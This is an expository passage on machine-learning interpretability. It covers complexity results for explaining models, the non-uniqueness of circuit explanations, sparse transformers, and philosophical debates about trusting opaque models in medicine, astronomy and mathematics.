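Nobody can prove that explaining a model is hard without first defining an explanation exactly. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, do this for models that take yes-or-no features and return yes or no. One of their definitions is the sufficient reason. A set *S* of features is a sufficient reason for a model *M*'s output on an input *x* if

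$$M(x') = M(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

So if someone knows the features in *S*, the other features can't change the answer. All the features together are always a sufficient reason, so the useful question is which sufficient set is smallest.

In the earlier spam filter example, the words "our" (0.5), "click" (0.5) and "meeting" (−0.4) gave an email a score of 0.6, above the threshold of 0.3. The smallest sufficient reason is that the email contains "our" and "click", because these two words keep the score at 0.6 or more whether or not "meeting" is there. "Our" alone isn't enough, since an email with "our" and "meeting" but no "click" scores only 0.1.

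A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for any linear model's answer. It ranks the features by how strongly they push towards that answer, then adds them to the reason in order until the remaining features couldn't reverse the answer, whatever their values.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for decision trees. The answers along the path to a leaf are always a sufficient reason, but there may be a smaller one. Suppose a tree asks whether a mole has an irregular border, then asks on both branches whether it is growing, and recommends a specialist for every growing mole. The path for a growing mole contains two answers, but "it is growing" is sufficient. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether a tree has a sufficient reason of a given size is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows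 a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

For a neural network, even checking whether a proposed set of features determines the answer is hard, because some unusual combination of the other features might change it. Trying every possible set with every combination of values for the remaining features takes about 3.5 billion cases for 20 yes-or-no features, and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ for 100.

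Barceló and colleagues compare the three types of model on four questions. "Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size:

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
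| Is there a sufficient reason of at most this size? | fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | #P-complete | fast | #P-complete |

Every label except "fast" marks problems that probably have no fast solution. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones, since they would stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly.

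Networks are the hardest to explain, or tied for hardest, on every question in the table, which fits their reputation. Whether linear models or trees are easier to explain depends on the question. The count that is hard for both linear models and networks can be approximated well and quickly for linear models, but probably not for networks. Under a further assumption, Barceló and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for similar ones with six.

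These theorems depend on unproved assumptions like P ≠ NP (that NP-complete problems have no fast solution). They also measure the work for a computer, not for a person. A computer might quickly find a sufficient reason for a linear model's decision, but a reason that contains 500 features would be little help to a patient.

### Finding the part of a network that does the work

Sufficient reasons describe the input, but researchers who study a network's internals often look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces a certain behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) calls a circuit sufficient if, with the rest of the network removed, it gives the same output as the whole network.

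A circuit can be sufficient for one input and fail on another. In the lamp network that counts switches, unit A alone is sufficient when one switch is up, because unit B is then zero. When both switches are up, A alone gives 2 instead of 0, so a circuit that works for all inputs needs both units.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for all possible inputs. The problem is still hard if the network is shallow or if a circuit close to the smallest possible size is acceptable. They also prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even in networks with only one hidden layer.

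They think this helps explain why existing methods often disagree about which circuit a network uses, and why some circuits that work on the test examples fail elsewhere. One popular method removes components one at a time, as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes. This method is fast, but the problem probably has no fast solution, so the method is unlikely to solve it.

Such a method can find a more modest kind of circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. It is a sufficient circuit with at least one unit known to be essential to it. An engineer can get one by removing units in any order until the output changes, then putting the last one back. That unit is essential, but the circuit may still contain many others that do nothing useful. Theorists are also looking for better guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, is about finding circuits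 automatically with provable guarantees.

### Are trained networks the hard cases?

However, these results concern the worst case. They show that, if the usual assumptions are right, no fast method works for every network, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to explain.

The proofs also use networks that nobody would train. Unit B in the lamp network is an AND gate (it returns 1 only if both inputs are 1), and a unit that computes max(0, 1 − *x*) is a NOT gate. Barceló and colleagues show that such units can implement any logical formula, so a network can contain an arbitrarily difficult puzzle, and some questions about the network can't be answered without solving it. The network that computed MD5 was a practical example, but its designers built the puzzle in deliberately.

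NP-complete problems are also often manageable in practice. One of them is finding values that make a logical formula true, and engineers have written programs that work reasonably well on many real cases of it. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the search for a circuit that explains the answer to one input into this form and use the same programs. Researchers couldn't do this for circuits that must work on all inputs, which an engineer would need for a guarantee about every input, unless computer scientists are wrong about which problems are harder.

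Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks may have some structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their evidence is mostly that current methods give conflicting or unfaithful results, which could also mean that the methods are poor. Results for individual networks are mixed. Researchers found a short explanation for the network that does clock arithmetic, but not for ARC's network with 432 parameters. No one has yet shown whether large trained networks are typically as hard to explain as the worst case or easier.

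### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even with unlimited computing power, researchers could also find that more than one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough for them to try every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three units each, and they trained it to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on, the rule for a staircase lamp with two switches.

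They found 85 circuits that computed the rule perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the units' activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

The lamp network shows how such ambiguity can arise. Unit A counts the switches that are up. Someone who treats any value above zero as "true" will call it an OR gate, while someone who treats only 2 as "true" will call it an AND gate. Interpreting the whole network requires a consistent set of such choices, but there can be many consistent sets.

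Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two:

- At least one input is on, and not both.
- Only *A* is on, or only *B* is on.

These correspond to the methods of the two lamp networks, which worked differently from each other. Here, however, a single network passed the test for both algorithms, with 159 perfect ways of matching them to its units. This demanding test involves changing an intermediate value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change inside the network, and checking that the two outputs still agree.

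The problem got worse with size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the number of units per layer from two to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling after about four tasks.

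All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can count every explanation of a large network. A language model has to do many things with the same units, which might leave less room for alternative explanations, but it also has vastly more units, which might leave more. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why it would.

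### Matching an algorithm to an untrained model

The tests become weaker still if researchers have more freedom in how they match an algorithm to a network. Concepts are often spread over several units, so researchers usually apply a function called an alignment map to the activations and look for the algorithm's variables in the result. Most studies use only linear maps, which roughly amounts to assuming that concepts are directions.

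*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, if a network performs a task correctly, any algorithm for that task matches it perfectly under some alignment map. The main further assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer could still lead to any output, and that the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps.

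Roughly, this works because a sufficiently complicated map can carry out the algorithm itself. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, the map can calculate any variable the algorithm needs, even if the network never does. The map can then translate a change in that variable into whatever activations produce the right output.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models from the Pythia family, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should complete with "Juana". The algorithm works out the order in which the names appear, then picks one. With a complicated map, it matched the models perfectly on new examples, even when the models' weights were still random. It also matched trained models that were too small to learn the task. A perfect match therefore may not show how a model does a task,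 or even whether it can do it.

With linear maps, the match became nearly perfect only after full training, and it improved roughly in step with the model's performance. This suggests that the linear version of the test measures something real. But there is increasing evidence that networks store some information in nonlinear ways, which a linear map would miss. If researchers allow any map, however, they can find a match for whatever they are looking for. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much nonlinearity to allow.

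### What could narrow the choice?

One option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that this still left more than one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that a completely different explanation should be rejected just because it involves one more unit. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to include a reason why the parts it leaves out don't matter. They also suggest testing each explanation in several independent ways. For alignment maps, one check is to try the same kind of map on an untrained copy of the network. If it works equally well there, the result probably comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

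These constraints would exclude many explanations, but there is no proof that they would leave exactly one.

Another response is that a network doesn't need a single explanation. Williams and colleagues see nothing wrong with dividing up a network in several ways. But in their examples from biology, descriptions such as those of cells and molecules fit together because they differ in level of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail, and these contradict one another about what the units compute.

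The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient. An engineer could likewise use the more convenient of two explanations of a network if their predictions matched in every case she cared about. The risk is that the predictions match on the inputs she has tried but differ on others.

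Non-uniqueness therefore seems less serious than it first appears. People can agree on the network's weights and on how it responds to any particular change that someone has tried. Competing explanations arise when people summarise the computation in terms of gates or concepts. There may be no single correct explanation of a network, but some explanations may still be useful, provided that it is acceptable to rely on incomplete ones.

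### When a simple model is just as accurate

Researchers could avoid both problems by using models that people can understand from the start. The usual objection is that such models are less accurate. Rudin, whose advice was to stop explaining black boxes and use simple models for important decisions, denies that this is generally true. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years:

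- If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the entire model, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which may use more than 130 pieces of information. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid made a similar comparison on data about more than 7,000 defendants:

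| Model | Features | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | up to 137 | 65.4% |
| Weighted sum of age and number of prior convictions | 2 | 66.8% |
| More flexible nonlinear model | 7 | 65.2% |

Rudin says such results are common for structured data, that is, tables in which each column already has a meaning, like age or blood pressure. She also argues that when many different models are about equally accurate on a dataset, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible but not guaranteed for every dataset, and someone still has to find the simple model.

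However, all three models in the table are wrong about a third of the time, so the data may contain little that a more complicated model could use. When the data contain more, a simple model may miss it.

Simple models work much less well on photographs and text. A defendant's age means the same thing in every case, but the pixel in row 40 and column 60 shows a different part of the scene when the camera moves. A filter that only counts words can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". People could first turn a photograph of a mole into meaningful measurements, such as the mole's width and the irregularity of its border, but a dermatologist would have to take these measurements or a network would have to estimate them. Rudin and her colleagues have built classifiers that label a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs. This makes the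 final step easier to follow, but the comparison still relies on the layers of a deep network.

So the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not always hold. When the data is a table of meaningful features, an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one, but nobody has found a short list of rules that can hold a conversation.

### Simple models are not automatically understood

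Calling a model simple doesn't explain how people understand it. In *ML interpretability: Simple isn't easy*, Räz (2024) examines the models computer scientists usually consider the most interpretable. He asks what it takes to understand the overall function such a model computes, leaving aside whether the model is right about the world.

He finds that people understand linear models and decision trees differently. In a linear model, an extra year of age has the same effect on the prediction for everyone, so someone who learns how the model behaves in one place knows how it behaves everywhere. In a tree, the predictions for people under 30 may be unrelated to those for people over 60, so a person has to start at the top and see how the tree divides up all the cases. The only functions that belong to both types are those that give everyone the same prediction.

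Räz also considers two more flexible types of model. A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

$$f(x) = \alpha + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

With an additive model, a doctor can look at one curve for age and another for the size of a mole, and add up the results. But a sum like this can't reproduce the model that multiplied the irregularity of a mole's border by its darkness, because there the effect of each depends on the other. Another type of model, called MARS, can include this product. It is built from functions that are zero up to some point and then rise or fall in a straight line, much like ReLUs. It can multiply several of these functions together, but each has to be simpler than the curves of an additive model.

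From these cases, Räz identifies four things that make a function harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complicated interactions between inputs. People can't simply add these into one score. A small decision tree may involve an interaction between five inputs and still be easy to read, because each step is a yes-or-no question. A linear model has no interactions, but nobody can keep track of one with thousands of inputs.

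Deep networks do badly on all four. Räz leaves open the possibility of understanding them, but expects it to take a combination of methods. His analysis also implies that choosing a simple model instead doesn't guarantee understanding, even if its formula fits on one page. The apartment-price experiment supports this, since people who saw all eight weights of a linear model were the worst at noticing one of its mistakes.

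### Language models with most of their weights at zero

Developers can also train a network so that its parts are easier to read, a middle option between a short list of rules and an ordinary network. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many units.

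To measure how sparsity affects circuit size, researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they held every other part of the model at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

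One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for this has only 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, attention uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. When the researchers removed only this circuit, the model did much worse on the task.

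Another circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far to determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues realised that this should cause a mistake. If each open bracket counts as 1, two of them among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, the same as one among ten, so the circuit should treat a long nested list like a short simple one. The model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure that nobody had noticed before is much stronger evidence for the explanation than a good fit to known examples.

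A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model with the same ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and is more capable, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Some of the extra computation comes from inefficient software and training methods that others could improve. Even so, Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

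The successes also come from easy cases. The researchers closely studied three circuits, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. They understood the one for closing quotation marks best. In circuits for more complicated tasks, many concepts were still spread over several units.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a later study of these models, reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The comparison included OpenAI's sparse coding model and a small dense Pythia model.

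Sparse models might also help people understand dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the unit in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. They suggest using this method to study narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, instead of explaining an entire model.

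How far this can go is unknown. Gao and colleagues think it plausible that sparse and dense transformers of all sizes share the same basic kinds of circuit. If they do, researchers could use a readable model as capable as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, to learn what to look for in much larger models. But Gao and colleagues also think capable models may do complicated tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, setting weights to zero would still produce small circuits for simple tasks such as closing quotation marks, but the circuits for harder tasks would stay too large for anyone to understand.

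## Can an opaque model be trusted, and can science learn from it?

Doctors, banks and scientists use models that nobody fully understands. Whether they should depends partly on what understanding would add. Beisbart and Räz ask whether interpretability is valuable in itself or only as a means to other things. Many people count understanding among the ultimate goals of science, but that doesn't settle the question, because scientists want to understand particular things. They want to understand melanoma, for example, and a network that recognises it may interest them only as a tool.

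As a means, interpretability has plenty of uses. Lipton listed five, which look like this for the mole network:

| Purpose | Question | How to find out without explaining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | How often is it wrong? | compare its labels with biopsies |
| Transfer | Will it work at another hospital? | test it on that hospital's photographs |
| Fairness | Does it serve some patients worse than others? | compare error rates between groups |
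| More information about a decision | What in this photograph led to the label? | no obvious way |
| Learning about causes | Are the signs it relies on connected with how melanoma develops? | no obvious way, since someone must first identify the signs |

Krishnan's advice to pursue such goals directly works well for the first three, if someone thinks to test the right hospitals and groups, but less well for the last two, where people want to know what the network responds to. This gives some support to Beisbart and Räz's view that understanding is an all-purpose means, like money.

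They also discuss the legal right to an explanation. Someone refused a bank loan mainly wants to know whether good reasons justified the refusal. To tell her, the bank has to explain its decision to some extent, but it doesn't have to explain everything the model does.

### Trusting a process without following it

Durán and Formanek think people can be justified in believing the result of a computation even if nobody can follow all its steps. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too.

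Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations and call their version computational reliabilism. If a simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time, scientists are justified in believing them. In Goldman's theory, the believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, and expect scientists to have reasons for thinking so. They describe four kinds of evidence:

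- **Verification and validation.** Scientists check that the program solves its equations correctly, then compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness.** Models with different structures agree. For example, two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of whole populations, agreed closely on its timing, though they differed by 5–10% on how many people would catch it.
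- **Track record.** Scientists know how well the techniques used to build the simulation have worked before.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the assumptions and say what range of results is plausible. This is weak evidence by itself, because an expert's views can be idiosyncratic.

Each kind of evidence relies on methods that must be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek leave open where this chain of reasons ends.

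In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the theory to medical AI, but some kinds of evidence apply less well there than others. Verification requires equations that the program is supposed to solve, and nobody has such equations for diagnosing melanoma. Engineers can confirm that the software multiplies correctly, but trust in the mole network has to rest mostly on comparing its labels with biopsies. Agreement between several networks is also weaker evidence if they all learned from the same photographs, because they may share the same mistake.

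### When the conditions change

Durán and Formanek acknowledge that a method with a good record in one field may be unreliable in another. Similarly, the espresso machine's owner can learn little from its record about how it will work with a different kind of bean.

Suppose a hospital tests the mole network on 10,000 photographs. The network is wrong on 5% of the 9,800 photographs of patients with light skin and 40% of the 200 photographs of patients with dark skin. It makes 490 + 80 = 570 errors, so it is right in 94.3% of cases. At a clinic where half the patients have dark skin, the same network would be wrong 22.5% of the time.

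The usual statistics wouldn't reveal this. From the hospital's test, a statistician would calculate that the true error rate is probably between 5.2% and 6.2%, but this range only accounts for chance variation among similar patients. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato objects that most studies of the reliability of networks apply standard error analysis to models that differ considerably from ordinary scientific ones.

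The clinic could discover the problem by testing patients with dark skin separately. Finding the right test is harder when nobody knows which difference matters. Doboszewski and Elder describe a model that Francisco Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained in 2022 on galaxies from simulated universes. It could estimate the amount of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But models trained on one family of simulations failed on galaxies from another, and the network's opacity made it hard to find out why. Real galaxies belong to neither family, so the model's accuracy on simulated galaxies is little evidence of how it would do on real ones.

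A model is therefore reliable only under certain conditions, and people need some way to tell which ones. Knowing what the model responds to would help. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity in medical machine learning is a problem to the extent that it keeps models from working on new patients or keeps doctors from making good decisions with them. If so, a hospital can tolerate much more opacity in a model it has tested on patients like its own than in one it is about to use in a new setting.

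### What a model can teach about the world

Accurate predictions are enough for some purposes, but scientists also want to know why things happen. In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued that scientists can only understand a phenomenon through theories they find intelligible. If the same is true of models, an opaque network could help a doctor identify a cancerous tumour without improving anyone's understanding of tumours.

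In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) disagrees. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon scientists want to understand.

Her first example is a model with almost no opacity. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If fewer than 30% of a coin's neighbours were of its own kind, he moved it to the nearest free square. The coins ended up in separate clusters, although the rule would have allowed quite mixed neighbourhoods. This showed how a city could become segregated without anyone wanting it to be. Knowing the path of every coin wouldn't have shown researchers whether real cities had become segregated this way. They had no evidence on that until they studied people's preferences about where to live, some twenty years later.

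Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. The first, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems. It was more accurate than competing models, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so knowing that a patient was tested is not very informative. The network had probably learned something about doctors' habits as well as about disease. Sullivan concludes it can suggest connections worth studying, but can't yet explain why people fall ill.

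The second network recognises melanoma in photographs, and its developers reported in 2017 that it did better than dermatologists. The link is much stronger here, because doctors already had extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. Sullivan argues that the network can therefore help doctors understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, and that it may reveal visual signs nobody had noticed. She adds that its developers trained it mainly on white skin and that it is unreliable on other skin tones. In her view, doctors can still learn from the network, but only about some patients.

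The third network predicted from dating-site photographs whether people described themselves as gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it correctly identified which of two people was gay 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network used grooming and how people pose for profile pictures, which hormones before birth don't explain. Sullivan concludes that scientists can't learn the origins of sexual orientation from this network, however accurate it is.

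Her comparison is good evidence that the link matters, but weaker evidence that opacity doesn't matter, because all three networks are equally opaque. If three plants get the same light but different amounts of water, a gardener can learn from them that water matters, but not that light is unimportant.

Critics also reject an analogy Sullivan uses. A climate program may calculate factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and a climate scientist can ignore how it does so because she knows what a factorial is. The critics reply that nobody knows the function of a mole network in the same way. No short rule gives the correct label for every possible photograph, and the rule the network follows is too complicated to state.

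Researchers don't fully understand why such networks work on new data. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels in collections of images, so there was nothing general left to learn, and found that networks could still memorise the labels. Networks of the same kind do well on new images when trained on correct labels, even though they could have memorised those labels instead. The critics argue that without knowing why a network succeeds, scientists can't rule out that it succeeds for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon they are studying.

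In 2018 members of the team behind the melanoma network reported that their algorithm was more likely to call a mole malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The medical evidence connects melanoma with the mole's appearance, so it supports the network's label only if the network based that label on the mole's appearance. To reduce link uncertainty, researchers therefore need to know something about what happens inside the network, or at least which features of the image affect its output.

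Much of the disagreement is about how much understanding to expect. A network can add to scientists' grasp of a subject by showing that certain signs go together and suggesting where to look next, but this isn't enough to explain why a disease develops. When Beisbart writes out a network's prediction about a mole as an argument, the key premise is little more than the claim that the network is right, which doesn't explain anything about moles.

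In a later paper on the risks of being wrong, Sullivan gives opacity a larger role. She argues that when mistakes would be more harmful, scientists need both stronger evidence for the link and a more transparent model.

### Finding an idea and defending it

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* argues that philosophers have worried too much about opacity because they overlook how scientists use networks. It relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they show that it is true. On this view, an idea can come from anywhere, including a dream or an opaque network, as long as scientists have independent grounds for accepting it.

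One of its examples is about knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities, such as a volume, and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues wanted to know whether the two descriptions are connected, so they trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured which inputs affected the network's accuracy most, and three stood out. From these, mathematicians constructed a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found exceptions to their first guess, corrected it, and proved that for every knot *K* of a large class

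$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj is another geometric quantity, and *c* is a constant. The proof doesn't mention the network, so someone can check it without knowing that one was used.

In the other example, from 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur. Given one block of ground that had an aftershock and one that didn't, it gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities. Three measures of stress that geophysicists hadn't thought relevant accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had only two adjustable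 numbers, so the better forecasts didn't require a deep network.

Using networks this way avoids the problem of opacity only because the network's output isn't the final result. A predicted protein structure or a diagnosis is itself a final result, so somebody has to justify it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* argues that accuracy on test data usually falls short of what scientific disciplines demand, and that nobody has established a theory of knowledge that supplies the missing justification. Durán and Formanek would presumably say that computational reliabilism is such a theory.

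Boge predicts that deep learning could open an unprecedented gap between discovery and explanation, because a network may rely on quantities that no theory contains. The two examples don't rule this out, because mathematicians had already defined all the quantities they gave the network, and the earthquake researchers had a stock of known quantities to try. If none of the known quantities had matched, the earthquake researchers would have learned that a better theory was possible, but little about what it would contain.

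### Checks around the black box

Scientists can sometimes use an opaque model's output as a scientific result if they have other ways to check it. Doboszewski and Elder study this for images of black holes, which the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration makes by combining data from radio telescopes around the world. The telescopes catch so little of the signal that many images would fit the data. The collaboration therefore runs several imaging programs that make different assumptions, and trusts the features that most of the results share, such as a bright ring. It doesn't trust the positions of bright spots on the ring, because they change with the method.

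The collaboration hasn't yet used machine learning for its official images, but it collects data faster than it can analyse them. In 2024 it published an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 based on observations from 2018.

Astronomers have already used an opaque model to search the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for the trails that asteroids leave in its pictures. First, 11,482 volunteers found 1,488 trails. A network trained on their work then searched the whole archive and flagged 2,487 more possible trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. The experts did not confirm nearly a third of the network's finds, but these errors did little harm because the experts checked every find. Their check did not protect against trails that the network missed.

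Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers can rely on an opaque method for familiar kinds of observation if its training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, they keep track of its likely biases, and they have tested it where other methods already give answers. For new kinds of observation, Doboszewski and Elder also want its results to agree with those of independent methods.

Agreement between two methods adds evidence only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose each method answers a yes-or-no question and is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree and are still wrong 10% of the time.

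A method called PRIMO has trouble meeting this condition. It learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, then produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. The finest details are beyond what the telescopes can resolve and come from what PRIMO learned from the simulations, so Doboszewski and Elder don't consider those details reliable. PRIMO's workings are fairly transparent, and Doboszewski and Elder are more worried about the simulations. For the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, no simulation passes all eleven of the collaboration's tests, and astronomers can't tell which assumptions are to blame. A method trained on these simulations may inherit their mistakes, even if everyone understands how the method works.

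### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a single check can be enough to trust a proof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. It rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or theorems it has already checked. A small core of the program does the final checking, so people have to trust that core, but not whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

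AI models now write many proofs that computers can check. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the mathematics papers OpenAI had posted the month before came with such proofs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It says that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof-checking program. Nobody can say in detail how the models found these proofs, but that doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

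This also answers part of Tymoczko's worry about the four-colour theorem, whose proof was too long for people to check by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof assistant could check in full.

People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. If someone accidentally defines "prime number" so that no number qualifies, Lean will accept a proof that every prime number is even. A correct proof may also be hard to learn from, because Lean's check can make mathematicians certain that a theorem is true without showing them why.

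Most uses of AI have no equivalent of Lean, which can check a formal proof because the proof contains everything needed to check it. A photograph of a mole doesn't contain enough information to confirm a network's diagnosis. A doctor can order a biopsy, but if she ordered one for every mole, she would have little need for the network. Software is closer to mathematics, because programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but nobody knows how to write an exact specification for "gives good medical advice". In other cases, acting on the model's output makes it impossible to check. A bank can see whether its borrowers repay their loans, but it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have done so.
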